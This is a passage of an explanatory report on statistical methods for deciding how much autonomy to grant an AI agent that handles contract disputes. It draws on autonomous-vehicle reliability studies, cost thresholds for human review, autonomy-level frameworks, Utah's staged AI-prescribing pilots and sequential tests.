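The RAND formula ignores everything the tester knew before the first mile. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior, with the danger shown by Beta(1, 2301). *Conservative Bayesian inference* reports the worst conclusion compatible with a few stated beliefs. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, adapted it to self-driving cars. It works as follows:

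1. **State only the beliefs that evidence supports.** For instance, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than some design goal, and certain that it is not below some tiny floor.
2. **Consider every prior that fits those beliefs.** There are infinitely many.
3. **Update each one with the test results.** Each gives a posterior probability that the failure rate is within the required limit.
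4. **Report the lowest of those probabilities.** Whichever prior is right, the assessor's confidence should be at least that high.

Nobody has to check the priors one by one, because Zhao and colleagues proved that the worst one puts all its probability on just two failure rates. When the tests produce no failures, one of the two is the design goal itself, since among acceptable systems the one that only just meets the goal is the least likely to produce a clean record. The other is just above the limit, since among unacceptable systems that one produces a clean record most easily. If c is the starting confidence in the goal ε, L is the limit and n is the number of failure-free tests, the lowest confidence is:

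c(1 − ε)ⁿ / [c(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − L)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues took the death rate of human drivers as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it meets the limit. That is a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million miles.

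For contract disputes, suppose the limit on severe failures is 1 in 1,000 and the goal is 1 in 10,000.

| Starting confidence in the goal | Disputes without a severe failure needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| RAND formula, no starting belief | 2,995 |

The 12 disputes raise a starting confidence of 90% to only 90.1%. They are nearly useless for assessing rare and severe failures, although they were quite informative about the success rate.

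If the floor is one in a million, a single severe failure raises the number of disputes needed from 830 to about 7,700. In the worst case, an acceptable agent would be almost perfect and would hardly ever fail, so the failure is strong evidence that this agent is not acceptable. No number of clean tests can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor never stated a belief about rates below it.

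A prior is conservative only for a particular claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior for the claim "the rate is below the limit" is not the worst prior for the expected failure rate, so reusing it to estimate the expected rate gives an answer that is too optimistic. An organisation that wants an expected number of severe failures therefore has to search again for the worst prior.

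### Reusing a clean record from other work

The organisation has only 12 disputes but 1,000 older tasks without a severe failure. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper deals with a similar case, in which a car has driven safely in one city and its maker wants to use it in another. The paper introduces a belief that the second city is no worse than the first.

If the maker is certain of that, the 69 million miles from the first city count in full and the car needs no testing in the second. If the maker is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million miles in the second city. If the maker is only 80% sure, the car needs 170 million, far more than it needed in the first city. Zhao and colleagues explain this apparent paradox by noting that the maker had a direct belief about the car's safety in the first city, but only this weaker, comparative one about the second.

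The worst-case prior for two contexts has three parts. Applied to the agent, with 90% confidence in the goal on the old families and 90% confidence that disputes are no worse, it looks like this:

- an 80% chance that the agent just meets the goal on both kinds of work
- a 10% chance that it is just over the limit on both
- a 10% chance that it is nearly perfect on the old work and just over the limit on disputes

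Clean results from the old families are evidence against an agent whose failure rate is over the limit everywhere, but they are not evidence against an agent that is bad only at disputes, because it would have produced the same clean record. The 1,000 old tasks and 12 disputes together raise the worst-case confidence from 80% to 84%. More old tasks could raise it to about 85% at most. Beyond roughly 2,200 old tasks, the confidence falls again, because a nearly perfect agent then explains the long clean record better than one that only just meets the goal.

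Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a more favourable case, a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. For each season separately, they assumed 80% confidence that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. They wanted to show that in summer it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. They set the "no worse than" belief at 90% because hazardous scenarios made up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer.

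With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter ones, the worst-case confidence was 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised it only to 0.899, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would have. More winter driving can raise confidence only up to a limit set by the stated beliefs and the two failure rates, because it cannot reduce the doubt about whether summer is worse.

The eight-to-one rate comes from a worked example with assumed beliefs, so an organisation shouldn't rely on it. The agent's case is also weaker. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues could point to fewer hazards in summer, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that contract disputes are no more dangerous than invoice matching. If the belief that they are no more dangerous is held at 50% instead of 90%, the same 1,000 old tasks and 12 disputes give a worst-case confidence of only 41%.

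Even a plausible "no worse than" belief can be wrong. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Across four cities, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin they had more. Waymo's newer figures put its injury crashes in Austin 84% below the human rate, so the problem may have been temporary or limited to minor crashes. Still, a prediction of Austin's early results based on the other three cities would have been wrong about which driver was safer.

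### Correlated tests

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for doubt about that assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure and the chance that a test fails if the one before it failed. The tests are independent if the two are equal, but if the second is higher, failures tend to cluster, and so do successes.

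Even slight doubt about whether test results are independent can greatly raise the failure rate that an assessor has to allow for. In one example, software passed 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor assumed the results were independent, they could be 99% confident that the failure rate was below 0.000047. If they gave a 0.35% prior chance to the results being positively correlated, that bound rose to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high.

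In such cases, a longer clean run can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. The first successes suggest that the software is good, but after enough of them another explanation fits better, such as that the tests all happen to be easy or that the grader misses failures. This doesn't happen if the software might be completely free of faults, but nobody can assume that of a language model. Salako and Zhao also found that a few early failures can help, because they show that the tests can reveal failures.

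An organisation can get the same benefit without waiting for real failures. It can include severe errors among the wrong settlements it plants to test the graders. If the graders catch them, the clean record is much less likely to be due to graders missing severe failures. Similarly, if the agent does well on deliberately hard disputes, there is much less reason to suspect that the tests were too easy.

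### Failures without labels

A log that records failures without their type can also mislead. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real hazard. It compares an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred with one who knows only the total number of failures.

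Both assessors reach the same conclusion when there are no failures, but after a single failure, one can need a thousand times as much further failure-free operation as the other to regain their earlier confidence. In one version, the assessor who knows the type can never regain it.

A good monitor might make almost all its mistakes in one direction, raising a false alarm now and then but practically never missing a hazard. A missed hazard is then strong evidence of a bad monitor, but a failure logged without its type is still compatible with a good one. An assessor with such an unlabelled log therefore gets a dangerously optimistic answer even when using a cautious method. Salako and Muhammad's remedy for old logs is to calculate the confidence for every way the failures could divide between false alarms and missed hazards, and report the lowest.

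Their study covers only missing labels and treats existing labels as correct. It is a good reason to record whether each of the agent's bad drafts contained a false statement, conceded a claim or proposed a wrong payment, even while there are too few such drafts to analyse.

### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

A critic could object that nobody believes these worst-case priors. They put all the probability on two or three exact failure rates, and the assessor can choose those rates only after seeing the results. A manager who always acted on the worst possibility consistent with the evidence would never let an agent do anything.

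Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, answer the first part. The assessor's beliefs are the ones stated at the start, and the worst-case prior only shows what those beliefs don't rule out. If the result looks far too pessimistic, the assessor can add another belief supported by evidence. As the stated beliefs become more detailed, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation.

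The method is sometimes less pessimistic than the alternatives. For example, it requires 69 million miles where RAND's requires 275 million. Zhao and colleagues add that a disappointing result is still useful because it shows how far the evidence falls short of the claim.

The reply is convincing for severe failures, where overconfidence does far more harm than delay, but less so for everyday ones. An organisation deciding how many clerks it needs to fix muddled replies should use the ordinary posterior, since planning for the worst case would leave it overstaffed.

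A better criticism is that the method may not be pessimistic enough. Its guarantee holds only if the stated beliefs are sound, and in the dispute table, changing only the starting confidence moves the requirement from 830 disputes to 5,710. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues would base that confidence on simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A general feeling that the agent is careful would not justify a starting confidence of 90%.

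### Separate records, and limits on what the agent can do

The organisation should therefore count failures separately at each level of severity. One log with columns for the severity and type of each failure is enough. Each level then has its own tolerable rate and test. The rates below are only illustrations, since the right ones depend on how much harm each failure does.

| Severity | Example | Tolerable rate | Failure-free disputes needed (95% confidence) | Time at 100 disputes a month |
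|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Muddled reply that a clerk rewrites | 1 in 10 | 29 | 9 days |
| Costly but recoverable | Overpayment that the supplier returns | 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 months |
| Severe | Large payment that the company can't recover | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 25 years |

The agent can earn the first of these within weeks and the second within a few months. No realistic trial will support the third.

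Reviewers will correct many more drafts than ever cause harm, so these near misses provide more data than severe failures do. Car makers similarly count how often a safety driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues recommend studying such events to find faults, but warn against using their frequency to measure safety. The count depends on how alert the supervisor is, and a better system may make its supervisor less alert. A falling trend also can't show whether the latest update made things worse. Fewer corrections to the agent's drafts could likewise mean that the drafts have improved or that the reviewers are tired.

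When the evidence cannot show that severe failures are rare enough, the organisation has to limit what the agent can do. It could set a payment cap in the banking software, outside the model, so that any payment above the cap fails whatever the agent writes. A test team can then check the cap by submitting thousands of over-limit payments in an afternoon, which it could never do with real disputes. The payments should vary in currency, format and route, because submitting the same payment 30,000 times tests only one case.

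The cap should also cover the daily total, or the agent could lose the same amount through many small payments. The team should repeat the tests when the agent changes, since a new configuration may send the bank kinds of request that the old one never did. Starting with small limits lets the organisation collect evidence in stages while keeping the possible loss affordable.

Software can't block every severe failure. It can stop a payment based on its amount, but it can't reliably recognise a sentence that admits liability. Replies that could bind the company should therefore still need a person's approval, however many ordinary disputes the agent has settled correctly.

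## Turning the estimate into an autonomy level

A payment cap and mandatory approval of binding replies limit the worst the agent can do. The remaining risk is in ordinary disputes, where a mistake wastes some money and some of a clerk's time. The organisation combines the 12 successes with the agent's record on other work and estimates that the agent gets 93.75% of disputes right. To set an autonomy level, it also needs to know the cost of a review, the cost of an error and the share of errors that reviewers catch.

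### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have long described automation in levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Five levels are enough for the back-office agent.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | In a contract dispute |
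|---|---|---|---|
| Propose only | Drafts, but takes no action | Do the work, using the draft if it helps | A clerk reads the draft and writes the reply |
| Approve each action | Prepares every action and waits | Approve or reject each one | A clerk approves every email and payment |
| Approve consequential actions | Acts alone except on a listed set of actions | Approve the listed actions | The agent requests a missing delivery note by itself, but a clerk approves any payment |
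| Check afterwards | Completes the task | Check every finished task | A clerk reads all closed disputes the next day |
| Sample | Completes the task | Check a random share | A clerk reads one closed dispute in ten |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels of autonomy after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the planning and tasks with it. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An approver steps in only in specified risky situations, and an observer can only monitor. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weaker one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

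The draft standard for banks by Hsu and colleagues defines five tiers, T0 to T4, by what the agent does and who takes over when it can't continue. A T0 agent can only read and suggest, and a T1 agent takes single actions when a person asks for them. At T2 the agent carries out a multi-step task, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a listed hazard. At T4 nobody approves actions as they happen, but software blocks forbidden ones and a person learns the result afterwards.

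Under this standard, the tier depends on what people do as well as on the settings. A T2 agent counts as T3 if the logs show that staff approve everything by reflex. Signs of real review include how long staff spend on each approval and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Hsu and colleagues add that a well-built T4 system can be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable.

Feng's scheme is more useful for designing how a user and an agent work together, and Hsu's for deciding who approves what. Neither scheme has separate levels for checking every finished task and checking only a sample. The difference matters for an agent with a short record because it determines how quickly the organisation learns about errors.

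### The cost threshold

Let p be the agent's success rate, c the cost of reviewing one dispute, L the cost of an error that gets through, and d the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost per dispute is (1 − p)L. If a clerk reviews each draft first, the organisation pays for every review and still bears the errors that the clerk misses:

c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L

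Subtracting one from the other shows that review saves (1 − p)dL in errors and costs c. Autonomy is therefore cheaper when:

p > 1 − c / (dL)

This assumes that an error costs nothing once a reviewer has caught it, and that reviewers never spoil a correct draft.

Suppose a review costs $6, an error costs $80 and reviewers catch 90% of errors. The threshold is 1 − 6/72, or 91.7%.

| Success rate | Cost per dispute if the agent acts alone | Cost per dispute with review |
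|---|---|---|
| 90% (average of the related families) | $8.00 | $6.80 |
| 91.7% (threshold) | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| 93.75% (combined estimate) | $5.00 | $6.50 |

The 12 disputes have changed the decision from review to autonomy, because the average of the related families is below the threshold and the combined estimate is above it. The margin is thin, though, with a 26% posterior probability that the true rate is below the threshold. If the organisation groups disputes with the document families, D and E, the estimate falls to 89.7% or less, and review is cheaper again.

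The organisation should check which of its figures affect the decision. At an estimated reliability of 93.75%, the agent's errors cost an average of $5 a dispute, so even perfect reviewers would not be worth $6 a dispute. The catch rate therefore doesn't affect the decision, but the cost of an error does, because review saves money once an error costs more than about $107.

Poor reviewers lower the threshold. If staff approve by reflex and catch only 30% of errors, the threshold falls to 75%. The agent is no more reliable than before, but the organisation gets less for its $6. When the threshold is low because review is poor, that is a reason to improve the review, or to limit what the agent can do, before removing the reviewer.

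If an error costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 1 − 6/1,800, or 99.67%. At the current estimate, autonomy would cost $125 a dispute and review $18.50. With the same prior, the estimate would reach the threshold after about 580 disputes without a failure. With a flat prior, which has one imaginary failure instead of two, it would take 298.

The formula also covers checks made after the action, which can recover only part of the loss. If half the cost of a caught error is recoverable, d is effectively 45%, and spending $6 to check each finished dispute is worthwhile only when the success rate is below 83.3%. At the same price, review before the action avoids more of the loss, so checking afterwards makes sense mainly when waiting for approval would be costly.

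An organisation might check a sample of disputes, such as one in ten, to learn whether its estimate is still right. The cost of checks and the savings from caught errors both rise in proportion to the share of disputes checked, so without that need for information, the cheapest choice would always be to check none or all of them.

### When the average is enough

The cost comparison needs only the mean of the posterior, not its width, because the cost of autonomy rises in proportion to the failure rate. If the true success rate is 85%, autonomy costs $4.80 more per dispute than review, and if it is 98%, autonomy saves $4.56. Averaging over the posterior gives a saving of $1.50, the same as using the mean of 93.75% directly. That average already includes the 26% chance that autonomy is the wrong choice.

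This reasoning works for losses that are small, independent and reversible. It fails when a run of errors would do more harm than the same errors spread out. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 disputes alone. The expected cost of its errors is $5,000, but there is a 5% chance that they will cost more than about $11,500. Handling more disputes doesn't average this risk away, because they all share the same unknown success rate. At the failure rate that produces the $11,500 loss, the total with review would be about $7,200. A company can still use the mean if it can absorb the extra $4,300, or if it would notice the problem after 100 disputes and bring back the reviewers.

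A lower bound should govern the decision in other cases. One is irreversible harm, because returning to review afterward can't undo it. Another is errors with a common cause. If 40 suppliers use the same contract template and the agent misreads a clause, it could make the same mistake 40 times before anyone complains. The third is an outside requirement, such as a minimum success rate in a customer contract, because whoever set it will want evidence that the agent meets it.

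If the organisation wants to be 95% sure that the agent exceeds the 91.7% threshold, the agent's 12 disputes are too few. The agent would need to handle 37 without a failure, or 55 with one failure. For the 99.67% threshold, it would need about 1,400 without a failure. Handling 580 without a failure would bring the mean up to that threshold, but there would still be a 41% chance that the true rate was below it.

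### Whether to fix a confidence level

Many organisations would prefer one rule for every task family, such as "no autonomy without 95% confidence". The main argument for such a rule is that it constrains managers. A manager who wants to save on reviewers can adjust the assumed cost of an error until the threshold falls below the estimate, but would find it harder to argue with a confidence level that the organisation set before the trial. An auditor can also check a fixed rule.

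A fixed level also protects against a wrong prior. Suppose the organisation tries the agent on 20 new families, and its true success rate is 90% in all of them. The agent would get 12 straight successes by luck in about six families, and a decision based on the mean would wrongly favour autonomy in each. The agent would have only a 2% chance per family of getting the 37 straight successes that the 95% rule requires. A correct prior would already allow for lucky records, but nobody can be sure of a prior based on five families.

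The argument against a fixed confidence level is that it ignores the stakes. If wrongly granting autonomy costs A and wrongly withholding it costs B, granting it is worthwhile when the organisation's confidence that the agent is good enough exceeds A/(A + B). A 95% rule therefore makes sense when a wrong grant costs 19 times as much as a wrong refusal. For the $80 disputes, the two mistakes cost about the same. Autonomy loses an average of $2.65 a dispute when the true rate is below the threshold, and review wastes an average of $2.94 when it is above. The organisation therefore needs about 47% confidence and has 74%, which is enough. If a failure could ruin the company, 95% would be far too low.

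*Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a method for finding the highest reliability level at which a system qualifies, rather than testing whether it passes at a fixed level. The system answers each question several times, and a person checks the most common answer on 50 to 100 questions. The reliability level is the number of correct answers divided by one more than the number checked. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% on school mathematics. A buyer can compare that figure with the level the task requires.

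The formula is convenient, but its result can be misleading when the record is short. An agent with 12 correct settlements out of 12 scores 12/13, or 92.3%, just above the threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 85% would get the same score 14% of the time. The score is closer to an average estimate than to a 95% lower bound, so a deployer still has to decide how much confidence to require.

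The organisation could stay disciplined without using 95% everywhere by writing down a confidence level for each class of error, based on A and B, before it sees any results. Reviewing 25 more of the $80 disputes would cost an expected $37.50 more than letting the agent handle them alone, and 25 more successes would satisfy even the 95% rule. That seems worth paying while the choice of comparison families is still in doubt.

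### Acting alone on some disputes

So far, we have assigned one autonomy level to the whole task family. An organisation can often do better by letting the agent act alone on some disputes and sending the rest to a clerk. In the earlier example, 90% of disputes are routine, with a 98% success rate, and 10% are contested, with a 60% success rate. The overall success rate of 94.2% supports letting the agent act alone on all of them.

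| Rule | Share reviewed | Cost per dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 100% | $6.46 |
| Agent acts alone on everything | 0% | $4.64 |
| Agent acts alone on routine disputes only | 10% | $2.36 |

Routing halves the cost because it directs review spending to the kinds of dispute where the agent makes most of its errors. The same 91.7% threshold applies to each kind of dispute, and the agent's reliability on contested ones is far below it.

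When no such feature is available, the agent's own stated confidence may help. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this at the data and evaluation company Scale AI. Their method, READY, chooses how much work to send to people in four steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of representative cases, and record whether each result was correct and how confident the agent said it was.
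2. On half the cases, find the confidence cut-off that meets the target success rate with the least human review. Results above the cut-off go through, and a person handles the rest.
3. Freeze the cut-off.
4. On the other half, calculate a 95% lower bound on the success rate of the agent and reviewers together. The agent qualifies only if the bound reaches the target.

If the agent keeps a share k of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the others right, the combined success rate is ka + (1 − k)h.

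Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 750 clinical audits. In one type, the agent had to decide from an intensive care patient's records whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen agent systems attempted every case and got between 66% and 76% right on the half used to choose the cut-offs. The researchers had no reviewers' results, so they assumed that a clinician would resolve 90% of the referred cases correctly.

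The next table gives the share of cases that five of the systems sent to review at each target. An asterisk means the system failed the lower-bound test.

| System | Accuracy alone | 71% target | 76% target | 80% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.8% | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5%* | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 1.1%* | 10.9%* | 37.6% |
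| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

The amount of review needed rises steeply with the target, and at 85% every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person. Systems with similar accuracy also needed very different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5 but needed a third more review at the 76% target, because its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only about five different confidence values, which left few places to set a cut-off.

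The GLM-5.2 results show why the last step matters. At the 76% target, the model's combined success rate on the second half was 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%. The researchers had already aimed five points above each target when choosing cut-offs. With that margin, 95% of the chosen policies passed, but only 46% would have passed without it. A cut-off usually performs better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

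Review could not raise the combined success rate above 90%, because reviewers were assumed to be 90% accurate and the agents did worse than that even on the cases where their confidence was highest. The conclusions about review burden depend heavily on this assumed accuracy, which nobody measured. Averaged over all the systems and targets, the share of cases sent to review was 53% with reviewers at 90% accuracy, 76% with reviewers at 80% and 39% with perfect reviewers.

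The cost threshold for the back-office agent is based on the assumption that reviewers catch errors and leave correct drafts alone. If clerks instead replaced each draft with their own settlement, and were right 90% of the time, review would lower the success rate from 93.75% to 90%. The organisation should find out which kind of review it has by grading some disputes after clerks have reviewed them.

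The systems' stated confidence was also a weak signal of whether an answer was right, with an AUC between 0.56 and 0.71, where 0.5 is random guessing. Chatrath and colleagues then added a rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a clinician. This slightly reduced the average review burden, from 53% to 49%, because those verdicts were wrong more often, although the researchers had expected the rule to waste reviewers' time. An organisation with 12 disputes can't tune a confidence cut-off, since this study used 375 cases to tune one and another 375 to test it. But it can write a rule in advance that sends contested disputes, or those with amended contracts, to a clerk.

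### Forecasting autonomy from old process logs

An organisation may be able to plan its routing before it has an agent. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used a multinational company's purchasing records, which covered 251,734 cases from order to payment and are close to the back-office agent's work. They built a simple simulated agent from the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%. In each situation, the agent chose the step that staff had most often taken next.

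The simulated agent passed a decision to a person if the situation had come up fewer than 50 times, the sums involved were large, or past staff had taken too many different next steps. The variation in next steps was measured in bits of entropy, where two bits is as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely steps.

With the limit at two bits, the prediction based on the old records was that the agent, acting alone, would match the staff's next step 67.5% of the time. The actual rate was 63.7%. Across all the limits tested, the gap between the predicted and actual rates averaged 3.4 percentage points and was at most 4.0. That is a good forecast from records alone, but it was too high in all three settings reported in detail. The combined estimate for contract disputes is only 2.1 points above its threshold, so a similar overestimate would reverse the decision.

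Success on single steps was also a poor guide to success on whole cases. At the two-bit limit, 42.3% of the test cases never triggered a referral, but the agent matched the staff at every step in only 16.1%. Loosening the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits cut human interventions from 3.0 to 1.9 per case, but the share of cases in which the agent had no mismatches in the steps it took on its own fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. An organisation that grades single steps therefore can't use the result as p in the cost formula if L is the cost of getting a whole dispute wrong.

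The percentages don't carry over to real agents. A mismatch means only that the simulated agent chose a different step from the staff, and its step may also have been acceptable. A language model that reads the documents would also choose differently from a program that copies the most common choice. The method is more useful for finding the steps where staff varied most, which in this company were mainly changes to approvals, prices and delivery terms. Keeping a person involved in those steps at first is sensible.

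### What deployers do

Deployers mostly limit an agent's autonomy by how they design the system. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 47% of deployed agents ran for fewer than five steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 had set the sequence of tasks in advance. An agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works alone within each step but can't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox where automated tests checked the results.

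Several teams in effect used the "propose only" or "approve each action" level. One agent that investigates faults in live software could read the systems and write bug reports, but engineers made any changes. Other teams gave the agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Teams also started with internal users, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems.

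Some teams also routed answers by confidence. A second language model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Only the random sample could reveal errors the scoring model had missed. Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge combined it with human review.

These practices suit teams with few graded results because they don't require an estimate of the agent's success rate, but they give little guidance on when to loosen the limits. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Much more capable models have since come out, so the typical number of steps may well have risen. But the insurance team would have the same difficulty with any model, because it learned about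 some mistakes only when a payment failed to arrive or a patient's approval was late.

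## Revising the level as results arrive and the agent changes

An autonomy level based on 12 disputes is provisional, so the organisation should decide in advance which results would raise or lower it. Utah wrote such a plan into a pilot, running until October 2027, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels without a doctor's visit. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

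### What the stages would prove

If the physicians found nothing wrong with the first 100 patients' prescriptions, the rule of three would put the system's failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. A clean record for 500 patients would put it below 0.6%.

The records will probably include some disagreements. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier cases. If the rate were exactly 96%, the physicians would have only a 1.7% chance of agreeing with all of the first 100 recommendations, and they would disagree with about 20 of 500.

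According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases before it can apply to advance. Hard stops are cases it must refuse or hand to a person, such as minors and pregnant patients. The office also describes heavier review than the press does, with two physicians approving each prescription in the first stage and monthly audits of at least 10% in the last. If the physicians agreed with 475 of 500 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 7%. The hard-stop requirement allows no misses, but if only 10 patients had a hard stop, a system that caught all 10 could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%.

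A physician's agreement with the system also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. One who sees the same photographs as the system may make the same mistake, and it may take weeks to find out that a treatment doesn't work.

Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, then check 5% to 10% of them each month. The draft lists what to measure but gives no numerical pass mark.

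The state has since changed the first step. Doctronic originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications advances separately after 250 of its own. The original rule had the problem of overly broad task families. If the groups matched the nine classes in the draft's drug list and the 250 prescriptions were spread evenly, each class would have about 28. Even with no errors, the failure rate in any one class could be as high as 10%. With 250 error-free prescriptions in each class, it could be no higher than about 1.2%. Some doctors wanted the state to go further, and HLB's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot.

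### Promoting at the first good moment

Utah's stages have fixed sizes. A manager watching results arrive may want to promote the agent as soon as its record looks good enough, but doing so makes mistakes much more likely.

Suppose the manager wants evidence that the agent succeeds on more than 90% of disputes. Success on the first 29 would provide it, because an agent with a 90% success rate has only a 4.7% chance of doing that. But if the manager promotes the agent after any run of 29 successes, an agent with a 90% rate has a 35% chance of promotion within 100 disputes and a 79% chance within 300, because each failure starts a new attempt and the manager ignores the earlier failures.

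### A test designed for repeated looks

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the *sequential probability ratio test*. The organisation chooses a success rate that deserves promotion and one that doesn't, here 97% and 90%. It also chooses how often it will accept each mistake, here 5% for promoting a 90% agent and 10% for refusing a 97% agent. The test then has four steps:

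1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the score by 0.97/0.90, or 1.078. After each failure, multiply it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3.
3. Promote the agent when the score reaches (1 − 0.10)/0.05, or 18.
4. Stop and refuse promotion when the score falls to 0.10/(1 − 0.05), or 0.105.

The score is how many times more likely the whole record is at a 97% success rate than at a 90% rate. It reaches 18 after 39 successes in a row. One failure cancels about 16 successes, and two failures in the first four disputes end the test.

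| Failures so far | Promote at dispute | Refuse if the latest failure came by dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | – |
| 1 | 56 | – |
| 2 | 73 | 4 |
| 3 | 90 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 | 38 |

A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need 103 disputes and would promote an agent that failed five or fewer. The sequential test takes about 70 disputes on average for a 97% agent and about 45 for a 90% agent. Wald's limits are approximate, but they work well here. The exact chance of promoting a 90% agent is 5.1%, and the chance of refusing a 97% agent is 6.7%.

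Results are less predictable for agents whose reliability falls between the two rates. An agent at 91.7%, the cost threshold from the previous section, would be promoted about 14% of the time, and one at 93.75%, the current estimate for disputes, about 40% of the time. An organisation that wants to promote most agents at 93.75% has to choose rates that are closer together, which makes the test longer. The organisation should also start scoring at the thirteenth dispute, because it chose the test after seeing the first 12 results.

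### Confidence sequences and the Bayesian reply

Wald's test gives only a decision, whereas a *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every dispute. There is a 95% chance that all the intervals, however many there are, contain the true rate, so the manager can check the results at any time and stop for any reason.

A simple version compares each possible success rate p with a flat prior. For an unbroken run of n successes, the flat prior gives a probability of 1/(n + 1), and a success rate of p gives pⁿ. The organisation rules out p once the flat prior gives the observed record at least 20 times the probability that p does. If p is the true rate, the ratio of the two probabilities has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20.

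Being free to check the results at any point means that more successes are needed to support the same claim. After 12 straight successes, the lower bound on reliability is 63%, compared with 78% for a test of fixed size that is checked only once. Ruling out a reliability of 90% or lower takes 69 straight successes instead of 29. More refined versions need fewer, but still more than the fixed-size test.

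Many Bayesians reply that when the manager planned to stop testing is irrelevant. Twelve successes turn the Beta(18, 2) prior into Beta(30, 2) whether or not the manager planned to stop at 12. If the organisation promotes agents only when it is 95% sure that their reliability exceeds 91.7%, then at most 5% of the agents it promotes will fall short, however often it checks the results. The calculation has to include the whole record, not only the latest good run.

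The reply is correct if the prior is correct. The limit applies to the average over all the success rates the prior allows, not to a particular agent whose rate is 90%. If the prior is too optimistic, checking the results often gives the manager more chances to act on the error.

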